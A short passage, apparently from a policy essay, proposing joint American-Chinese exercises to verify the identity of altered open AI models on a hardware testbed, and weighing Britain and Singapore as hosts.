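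The most promising combination would put a joint test on a hardware testbed. American and Chinese teams would inspect altered versions of an open model running on a small cluster like Lucid's. They would use the cluster's records to check which version was serving the simulated customers, and a government institute would referee. The teams would practise testing models and verifying their identity together, and the engineers would have a Chinese counterpart to argue with about false alarms. This would also largely address RAND's concern about leaks, since the model would be public and the tasks mathematics puzzles. RAND's advice is much harder to follow when each side tests the other's secret model for hacking ability.

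Milton wants the British institute to host joint verification experiments with companies and governments, and hopes for international ones in 2027. Britain has the expertise, and American developers already know its testers. The Chinese government might not regard a close American ally as neutral, so a Chinese institution would probably need an equal role in planting the breaches and judging the results. Singapore, whose institute has led several joint exercises, might be an easier place to start.
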